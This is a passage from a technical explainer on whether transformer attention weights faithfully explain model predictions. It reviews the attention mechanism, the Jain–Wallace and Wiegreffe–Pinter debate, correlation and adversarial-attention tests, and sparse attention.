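# Can transformers be explained from their own architecture? The evidence on self-attention as an explanation

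## How attention works and what explaining a prediction means

A transformer is a neural network that processes a text by repeatedly mixing information between its words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Each time a transformer reads a text, it computes attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that set how much each position in the text draws on the others. The weights for one position sum to one, so they look like shares, and software can display them as highlighted words or as a grid. People often present this display, called an attention map, as the reason for a model's output. For example, a classifier might rate a film review five stars, with a map that highlights "loved" and "good". Does the map show why the model gave that answer?

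When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they wrote that self-attention, in which the positions of one text draw on each other, "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) describes how researchers came to treat attention as an explanation. Training had already made models concentrate on part of their input, so researchers took the parts with the most attention to be the most important, and an explanation seemed to come "for free". The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists some interpretability among the advantages of attention. Whether the inference from attention to importance is sound depends on what the attention weights do inside the computation and on what one expects of an explanation.

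### One attention head, step by step

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting vector for that position. Each layer of the network takes the vector from the previous step and turns it into a new one, called a hidden state.

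Attention happens in units called heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three trained matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To compute its output at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position *j* (it multiplies the entries pairwise and adds them up). It divides each result by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the number of entries in a key. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

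$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* gives the form in which Vaswani and colleagues state it:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division keeps training stable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance *d<sub>k</sub>*. Without the division, vectors with many entries would therefore produce large scores, which push the softmax into a region where the gradients used for training are almost zero.

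This example uses invented numbers to compute one head's output at "film" in the tokens "a dull film". Each key has four entries, so the divisor is 2, and the query is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) | (0.90, 0) |
| dull | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.67) |
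| film | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 0) | (0.49, 0) |

The last column adds up to (1.39, 0.67), which is the head's output. An attention map would highlight "dull", which has two thirds of the weight, but "a" contributes the most to the output because its value vector is ten times as long. Value vectors in a real model may differ less than this, but the formula allows it, because the attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, and the value vectors come from a separate matrix.

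### From one head to a whole model

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer has eight heads per layer. Its hidden states have 512 entries, and each head works with vectors of 64. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end, multiplies them by another trained matrix, and adds the result to the vector that entered the layer. This addition, called the residual connection, lets a position's existing information pass to the next layer even when every head gives that position a weight near zero.

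Next comes a feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward network expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. A second residual connection then adds the network's input to its output. A normalisation step follows each residual addition. The original model stacks six such layers in the part that reads the source sentence and six in the part that writes the translation. At the end, one more matrix and a softmax convert the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Attention weights describe only one operation in this sequence and don't show what the feed-forward layers do.

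Later models mostly kept either the encoder or the decoder of the original design. Encoder models let every position attend to every other, before and after it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known encoder model, BERT, by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the context on both sides. BERT places a special marker in front of every input, and for classification tasks a small output layer uses the marker's final hidden state. Decoder models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, generate text, so each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. Devlin and colleagues note that the smaller BERT model and the first GPT have nearly identical architectures apart from the mask.

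The number of attention weights makes them hard to show to a user. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 128 tokens, each head computes 128 × 128 weights, which makes about 2.4 million across all heads. Any attention map that fits on a page is therefore a selection or an average, and whoever draws it decides which layers and heads to include.

### The older model behind the 2019 dispute

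The best-known argument about attention as explanation concerned a much simpler machine. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set off the dispute with experiments mainly on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text in order and computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current word, *h<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*h<sub>t−1</sub>*, *x<sub>t</sub>*). Their main model, a BiLSTM, does this in both directions. A single attention layer on top then assigns one weight to each hidden state, forms the weighted sum, and passes it to an output layer:

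$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here *θ* stands for the trained parameters of the output layer and *σ* for the function that turns its output into a prediction. For a text of 128 words, the model computes 128 attention weights, and everything it has extracted from the text must pass through the weighted sum they define. This seems to be the setting where attention weights are most likely to serve as an explanation.

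Even so, the weights apply to hidden states, each of which can mix information from several words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a plain-language account of their reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) give the example of a vector at the word "movie" that is only 80% built from "movie", with the rest coming from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector does not mean that the word "movie" alone was important. In a transformer the difficulty grows with depth, since the heads in layer 12 combine hidden states that have already been mixed eleven times. Residual connections also let information bypass the heads, a route the recurrent classifier lacks. Results about the older models, whether they support or challenge attention as an explanation, therefore do not carry over to transformers without further evidence.

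### Faithful and plausible explanations

People can judge an attention map by whether it looks sensible or by whether it accurately describes the model, and much of the early disagreement came from confusing the two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a system that forecasts rain and gives the anger of the god of thunder as its explanation. Nobody would find this plausible, but if the system did base its forecasts on that premise, the explanation would be faithful and would tell the designer about a serious flaw.

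The reverse case is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Asking people whether an attention map makes sense cannot settle whether it is faithful, and neither can measuring whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every map is wrong about what the model relied on. The same reasoning applies to models, including attention models, that their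 designers advertise as "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg treat that label as a claim that needs testing.

How to test it is less clear, since researchers have no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions beneath the existing tests:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
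- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps, so a test that relies on the first assumption may reject an accurate explanation. Word highlighting depends on the third, which fails for the phrase "not bad" because the effect of "not" depends on the word after it. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that any explanation simplifies the model and must therefore fail on some inputs. They would assess how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, rather than simply calling it faithful or unfaithful. This seems the right standard for attention maps too, so a single counter-example does not show that a map is worthless everywhere.

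### Scoring words without attention

Attribution methods score each input token's contribution to the output, and they do not need attention to do so. One family uses gradients. If *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the model's score for class *c* and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of token *i*, the gradient of *f<sub>c</sub>* with respect to *x<sub>i</sub>* measures how fast the score changes when that vector changes slightly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call the length of this gradient the model's sensitivity to the token. They distinguish it from saliency, the token's effect on this particular prediction, which can be estimated as the dot product of the gradient and *x<sub>i</sub>*. For example, if a model computes 5*a* + *b* for the input *a* = 0.1, *b* = 2, it is five times as sensitive to *a* as to *b*, but *b* contributes 2 to the result and *a*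 only 0.5.

The other common method is to leave a word out, run the model again and record the change in its output. This takes *n* + 1 runs for a text of *n* words. Jain and Wallace measure the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of output probabilities. If deleting "loved" lowers the predicted probability that a review is positive from 90% to 60%, "loved" scores 0.3. This method includes any influence a word has by shifting attention, which their gradient scores exclude because they held the attention weights fixed.

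Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered has no good reason to prefer attention weights to attribution scores. Attribution typically follows the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single point along it. Their argument is strong for that purpose, but they acknowledge that attribution also has flaws. Removing a word to test its importance may produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is odd. Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing where a model has fitted its data well, even for a word that matters. Disagreement between attention and an attribution score is therefore evidence against attention, but not proof, because the score could be wrong.

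### Three meanings of "explained from the architecture"

Explaining a transformer from its own architecture may mean using its design alone, the attention weights it computes for one input, or its trained matrices. Each kind of explanation needs different evidence.

The design is the list of operations set out above: how many layers and heads there are, how they connect, and which formula each applies. It is the same for every input, so it cannot explain why the model calls one review negative and another positive. It is also the same for a trained BERT and for a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a general form of this point from Adebayo and colleagues: if a method's output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, it explains nothing about the model. An account drawn only from the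 design fails this test because randomising the weights leaves the design unchanged.

A transformer's design can explain its limits. A decoder's prediction cannot depend on later tokens. Without the added position vectors, an encoder could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because shuffling its input would only shuffle its hidden states. These explanations cover only what every model of the type can or cannot do.

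*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives decision trees as an example of a model whose structure is its explanation. A decision tree's structure includes the tests learned in training at each branch, so the counterpart in a transformer is the architecture together with the trained matrices.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, stress that attention weights are "input dependent and *not model parameters*", which is easy to miss because both are called "weights". Since attention weights vary with the input, they are at least candidates for explaining a single prediction. But they may not carry enough information to do so, because they omit the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and Brunner and colleagues prove that different attention weights can produce the same output from a head.

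The model's matrices stay fixed after training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the main early work on explaining transformers from these matrices. From a head's query and key matrices, one can compute the score it would give any pair of hidden states, including pairs that never arise in a particular text. This kind of explanation covers a whole class of behaviour, but explaining a single prediction also requires the input. The design, matrices and input are enough to recompute the output exactly, but there are too many parameters for a person to follow one by one. Even the smaller BERT has 110 million.

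## Swapping the attention weights: Jain and Wallace, and the reply

If attention weights explain a prediction, moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this by replacing the attention weights in trained text models and recomputing the output. They also tested whether attention weights rank a text's words in roughly the same order as gradients and leave-one-out scores do. The attention weights in their recurrent models often failed both tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the replacement test gave the experimenters too much freedom, and proposed four tests of their own.

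### The models and the data

Jain and Wallace used twelve datasets. Seven ask for a choice between two labels:

- whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST, 19 tokens on average)
- whether a whole film review is positive (IMDb, 179 tokens)
- whether a tweet reports a bad reaction to a drug
- whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups)
- whether a news article covers world affairs or business (AG News)
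- whether a hospital discharge summary of about 1,900 tokens belongs to a patient with diabetes (Diabetes)
- whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic, from summaries of about 2,200 tokens (Anemia).

In four more datasets, the model answers a question about a passage. In the remaining dataset, it classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or doing neither.

Jain and Wallace compared their main model, a BiLSTM, with a simpler one they trained that passes each word's vector separately through one small layer, so the hidden state at "waste" depends only on that word. An attention layer then averages these hidden states, as in the BiLSTM. This averaging encoder performed about as well as the BiLSTM on the classification tasks but much worse at answering questions. Jain and Wallace mostly used additive attention, in which a small trained network scores each hidden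 state. The scaled dot product that transformers use gave similar results.

### Comparing two rankings of the same words

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Take every pair of words in a text of *n* words and check whether both rankings put the same word of the pair first. If the rankings agree on *C* pairs and disagree on *D*, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

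Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings, and −1 for reversed rankings. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on the order of 70% of the pairs, and a tau of 0.1 means they agree on 55%. Random rankings would agree on about 50%.

For each test text, Jain and Wallace computed tau between the attention weights and the other importance scores. The table gives the averages for some of their datasets. Where it shows two values, there is one for each class.

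| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's attention weights had almost no correlation with gradient-based measures of word importance. On Anemia the correlation was moderate, and it was statistically significant for every text mainly because the texts are so long. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated more strongly with each other than either did with the BiLSTM's attention. The average gap was more than 0.2 on every dataset except the sentence-pair one.

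The averaging encoder uses the same kind of attention layer on the same data, so Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden states cause the problem, because they mix information from several words. But part of the averaging encoder's high score follows from how the gradient is calculated. In that model, a word affects the output only through its own hidden state, so with the attention weights held fixed, the word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. The comparison is still useful because it shows that attention maps work fairly well when each hidden state represents only one word.

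### Shuffling the weights, and searching for distant ones

The other two tests change only the attention weights and leave the hidden states as they are. Jain and Wallace measure the effect on the output with the total variation distance (TVD), which they also use for their leave-one-out scores. With two labels, TVD is the change in the probability of either one.

In the shuffling test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. For many texts this change was small, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention. But when the model had detected signs of diabetes, shuffling changed its prediction a great deal, probably because a few words in the summary identify the disease almost by themselves.

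Random shuffles might miss the most misleading alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. They needed a measure of how far apart two sets of attention weights are, and chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\left(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}\right), \qquad \bar{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}$$

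KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p<sub>t</sub>* log(*p<sub>t</sub>*/*q<sub>t</sub>*), a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and has a maximum of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), reached when no word has weight in both sets. In a two-word text, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.37.

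For a single alternative *α*′, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\alpha'} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here *ŷ*(*α*′) is the output probabilities under the alternative weights, and *ε*, the largest change allowed, is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, Jain and Wallace looked for several alternatives at once, each far from the original and from the others. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as far from the original as possible but left the output practically unchanged. The positive Diabetes cases were again an exception.

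Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review that concludes "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM gives the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and its attention map highlights "waste", a plausible reason for the prediction. The search then produced a map that highlights "was" instead but leaves the output at 0.01. For this review, the tau between attention and gradients is 0.29, and shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a reader has no grounds for choosing one map over the other as the explanation.

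### Why different weights can give the same prediction

The model's last step accounts for much of this. The output layer takes the dot product of its parameters *θ* with the weighted sum of hidden states, and that equals the weighted sum of the separate dot products:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Each position therefore has its own score, *θ* · *h<sub>t</sub>*, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of these scores. That average must lie between the lowest and highest scores, so when the scores are close together, changing the attention weights cannot move the prediction far.

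A three-word text is enough to show this. The scores below are invented, and the function *σ* turns their weighted average into the probability that the text is positive.

| Hidden states | Scores of the three words | Output with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Output with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | −4.4, −4.6, −4.8 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Different | −6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.475 |

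If the words' hidden states are similar, moving most of the attention from the first word to the third leaves the output at about 0.01, as it did for the film review. If the hidden states differ, the same move changes the output from a confident negative to a value close to 0.5.

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) checked whether the hidden states of real models are similar in this way. They computed the cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the average hidden state of its text, then averaged these cosines. A value of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. Their LSTM models, recurrent networks of the kind Jain and Wallace used, scored between 0.43 and 0.77 depending on the dataset, while vectors pointing in random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30. Mohankumar and colleagues offer this similarity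 as one potential reason for the shuffling results. They are right to be cautious, because a cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, which is not very similar, and the prediction depends on each state's score, not its direction as a whole.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, examined the scores directly by passing single hidden states to the output layer. In one SST sentence they plot, most words gave nearly the same probability as the full model, including words unrelated to sentiment. The average probability from a single state was 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST, but only 0.57 on Anemia, where 0.5 would mean no information. Similarity between hidden states is therefore a much better explanation for some datasets than for others.

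Shuffling also hurt the performance of their own models. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. Shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by about 4 points (out of 100) on AG News, 5 to 7 on SST, 13 to 23 on IMDb and 14 to 37 on 20 Newsgroups, depending on the attention formula. On Diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. These results are compatible with Jain and Wallace's claim, which was only that for many texts the output changes little when the attention weights change. But they rule out the stronger reading, found in some later discussions, that a trained recurrent model hardly uses its attention weights at all.

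Both groups then tried to repair the models. Mohankumar and colleagues added a training penalty for similar hidden states. On IMDb this reduced the average cosine similarity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy only from 89.5% to 88.5%, though on the CNN questions accuracy fell from 63% to 58%. Shuffling the attention of the repaired models changed their outputs substantially, and the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Tutek and Šnajder instead penalised the distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word. Shuffling the attention in their IMDb model then lowered F1 by 43 points, up from 13, while F1 with intact attention fell by about one point. Attention weights can explain a prediction only if the prediction depends on them, but that dependence isn't sufficient, and Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods are not foolproof.

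### The reply: "an" explanation, and weights that belong to a model

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing but criticize the swapping. One objection is that a trained component computes the attention weights, and its parameters were learned together with those of the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced that component's output with weights found by a separate search for each text. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so the search could adjust about 179 numbers to reproduce a single output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised that it succeeded. Its success did not show that any model would compute such weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce them.

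Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention may provide one explanation of a prediction even if it isn't the only one. Several weightings can lead to the same prediction, but the model computed one of them, and the existence of others does not make that one false or meaningless.

The strength of this second objection depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants a plausible account can accept several, but someone who reads the map as faithful usually wants to know whether the prediction depended on the highlighted words. For the film review, the swap is evidence that the prediction did not depend on giving "waste" more weight than "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for a unique answer is well defined under this stricter sense of explanation, and they see value in testing alternative weights. In that sense, they object only to how Jain and Wallace carried out the test.

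### Does the task need attention at all?

The simplest of the four tests checks whether attention contributes anything. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value, so it took a plain average of its hidden states, and compared its F1 with the ordinary model's.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
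| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three datasets the attention layer makes almost no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these are poor test cases ("attention is not explanation if you don't need it"). They drop the two news datasets and keep SST as borderline. This also matters for the correlation test, because Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups.

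This reasoning has a gap, because a model trained with uniform weights can adapt the rest of its network to them. When Tutek and Šnajder made the weights uniform only after training, F1 on 20 Newsgroups fell by 10 to 35 points. So a model that learned to use attention may depend on it even though the task can be solved without it, and a user who looks at an attention map wants to know about that particular model.

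The result does not simply carry over to transformers either. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran the same comparison on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On SNLI, the dataset Jain and Wallace had used for judging how two sentences relate, uniform attention reduced the BiLSTM's accuracy only from 0.807 to 0.804, but reduced DistilBERT's from 0.871 to 0.770. On film reviews, DistilBERT lost only about one percentage point. A transformer moves information between words only through attention, so a large loss on sentence pairs is to be expected. Some of the loss may also arise because DistilBERT was pre-trained with ordinary attention.

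### How much do attention weights vary anyway?

Jain and Wallace reported how far they could shift the attention weights, but not how much the weights of two ordinary models differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this baseline by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across the models, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found are unusual there. For Diabetes texts without signs of the disease, the weights varied a lot between training runs, so finding very different weights is less impressive. That variation should still concern a doctor who reads the weights as an explanation.

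### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the attention weights pick out informative words. They built a small network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, then takes a weighted average of the results. If the BiLSTM gives more attention to words that matter for the label, imposing its weights on this simpler network should improve the network's predictions. They compared four sets of weights: uniform weights, weights the small network learned for itself, weights from the ordinary BiLSTM, and weights from an adversary, a BiLSTM trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The table shows the resulting F1 scores.

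| Imposed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the small, context-free network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with uniform weights or the weights it had learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even did better than a BiLSTM with uniform attention. The adversary's weights worked poorly on three datasets, and on SST and IMDb they did far worse than uniform weights.

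On Anemia the adversary's weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, which contain many positive cases and a few predictive words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. As a result, the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original there than on the other datasets. Uniform weights already reach 0.873 on Anemia, so the test can show little difference between useful and unhelpful weights. SST has the same problem, since uniform and BiLSTM weights differ by only 0.012. Most of the positive evidence therefore comes from Diabetes and IMDb.

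This test shows that the BiLSTM's attention is not arbitrary, but it is much more doubtful that it shows the attention is faithful. Weights that help another model must fall on words that are informative about the label, but the BiLSTM may have used those words differently or relied on others as well. The test can also penalise accurate attention weights. For example, the adversary might store information about "waste" in the hidden state at "was" and attend to that state. Its weights would correctly show which state it used, but they would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was" at that position.

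### An adversary that has to compute its own weights

The adversary also served as a test in itself, and it answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection to the swapping. Instead of choosing weights text by text, they trained a complete second model *M<sub>a</sub>* to copy the predictions of the ordinary model *M<sub>b</sub>* while moving its attention away. For each training text the quantity to minimise was

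$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on different attention. One set of parameters now has to work for every text.

Such models exist. Adversaries whose attention diverged from the original by at least 0.4 on average matched the original F1 on all four datasets. On IMDb, an adversary with a divergence of 0.62 still scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the ordinary model. F1 did fall on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.690, when the divergence reached 0.65. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they argue that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search considerably exaggerated the effect, because a trained adversary's predictions change more for the same change in attention.

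Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. Accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when they reused a trained BiLSTM's parameters and optimised for attention weights far from the originals, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained an entirely new model with the same aim. They infer that the new model moves information to other hidden states, a possibility that undermines the test with the simpler network.

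The trained adversary computes its own attention weights, but it is a different model from the one whose attention map is in question. Using its attention to show that the original map is wrong means assuming that two models with the same predictions reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption, and it is unsafe. Jain and Wallace's swap avoids the problem by keeping the original model, but it uses weights that the model would never compute.

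Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion is more modest than their title suggests. They confirm that alternative attention weights can be found for LSTM models on some tasks, and say this should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They also hold that the attention weights in their models capture something meaningful about how words relate to the label, and that attention can still serve people who need only a plausible account. A practical worry remains because other researchers have trained models to show misleading attention with little loss of accuracy, as Tutek and Šnajder note.

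### Is agreement between methods a fair test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter did not question the correlation results, but later work did. Neely and colleagues examined whether attribution scores are a suitable standard by measuring how closely established attribution methods agree with one another. They compared five methods: LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text, and four that calculate scores from inside the network (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP). They applied each method to 500 test texts from each of five datasets.

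The mean tau between attribution methods was 0.27, so two methods ranked a pair of words in the same order about 63% of the time. Attention's mean tau with these methods was 0.17. By the standard Jain and Wallace applied to attention, at most one of these methods could be close to the truth. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to judge explanations unless they know the correct ranking from another source.

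The separate figures for the two models suggest, more narrowly, that the correlation test is still somewhat informative about the older models but reveals very little about transformers. On the BiLSTM, the attribution methods agreed with each other at 0.43 and with attention at only 0.18. For film reviews, agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT reached 0.73 on IMDb and 0.87 on SST. Attention did differ from the other methods on this model, as Jain and Wallace had reported. On DistilBERT, the attribution methods agreed with each other at just 0.11, and attention (which Neely and colleagues combined across layers) agreed with them slightly better, at 0.17. The attribution methods therefore provide no stable standard for judging attention in transformers.

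The choice of Kendall's tau probably also made the correlations look weaker. Tau counts every pair of words equally, and most words in a long text hardly matter, so much of the score depends on how the two methods rank unimportant words such as "the" and "of". Mohankumar and colleagues call tau correlations misleading for this reason and use Pearson's correlation, which gives most influence to the few words with large scores. For ordinary LSTMs, they report correlations between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace's tau was about 0.1. The models and gradient calculations differ somewhat, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that attention and gradients often give high scores to the same few words and rank the rest differently. On other datasets Pearson's correlation was low too, for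 example 0.19 for detecting paraphrased questions.

Jain and Wallace anticipated this criticism. They argued that noise from unimportant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but it did so to a lesser extent, which is a fair answer to the claim that noise explains everything. They also acknowledged that agreement might be strong for the top few words, and the later figures make this likely for some of their datasets.

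### Sparse attention

The softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so every word in a text gets some attention. One proposed remedy is to replace the softmax with a function such as sparsemax, which sets many weights to zero. If only five words of a review get any attention, the explanation seems shorter and clearer.

Meister and colleagues tested this on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups, using a BiLSTM and a small transformer with two layers and one head per layer. They measured importance separately for hidden states and input words. Sparse attention strengthened the correlation between attention and gradients for hidden states, with tau rising from 0.77 to 0.98 in the BiLSTM on IMDb. For input words, tau fell from 0.36 to 0.31 in the same BiLSTM and from 0.67 to 0.44 in the transformer. But in the BiLSTM on SST, tau for input words rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

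Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influence each hidden state, on a scale where 0 means a single word and 1 means all words equally. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the result was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. A sparse attention map therefore identifies a few hidden states, each of which still draws on much of the text. They conclude that there is no good reason yet to believe that sparse attention makes models easier to interpret, though they note that Treviso and Martins found it helpful by a different measure. Meister and colleagues' own results are mixed, and are better described as showing no reliable benefit than as showing harm.

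More favourable results also leave a gap between hidden states and words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked only whether attention favours the hidden states that carry the most information about the model's output. In a BiLSTM with additive attention it generally did, except where the weights were nearly equal. The scaled dot product, which transformers use, did less well. Even where attention ranks the hidden states correctly, a reader who wants to know which words mattered still has to find out what each state contains.

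## Deleting or shifting attention: from text classifiers to language models

Jain and Wallace moved attention from some words to others. A simpler test is to set an attention weight to zero and see whether the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this test on text classifiers at about the same time, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, and other researchers have since adapted it to language models. Their results give attention some support as an explanation, because items with a large weight matter more often than items with a small one. But many heavily weighted items make no difference to the prediction, and the deletion test has its own flaws.

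### Zeroing a weight in a text classifier

Serrano and Smith deliberately held attention to a low standard. They checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, without considering which words those states came from. Their model sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from three other sites.

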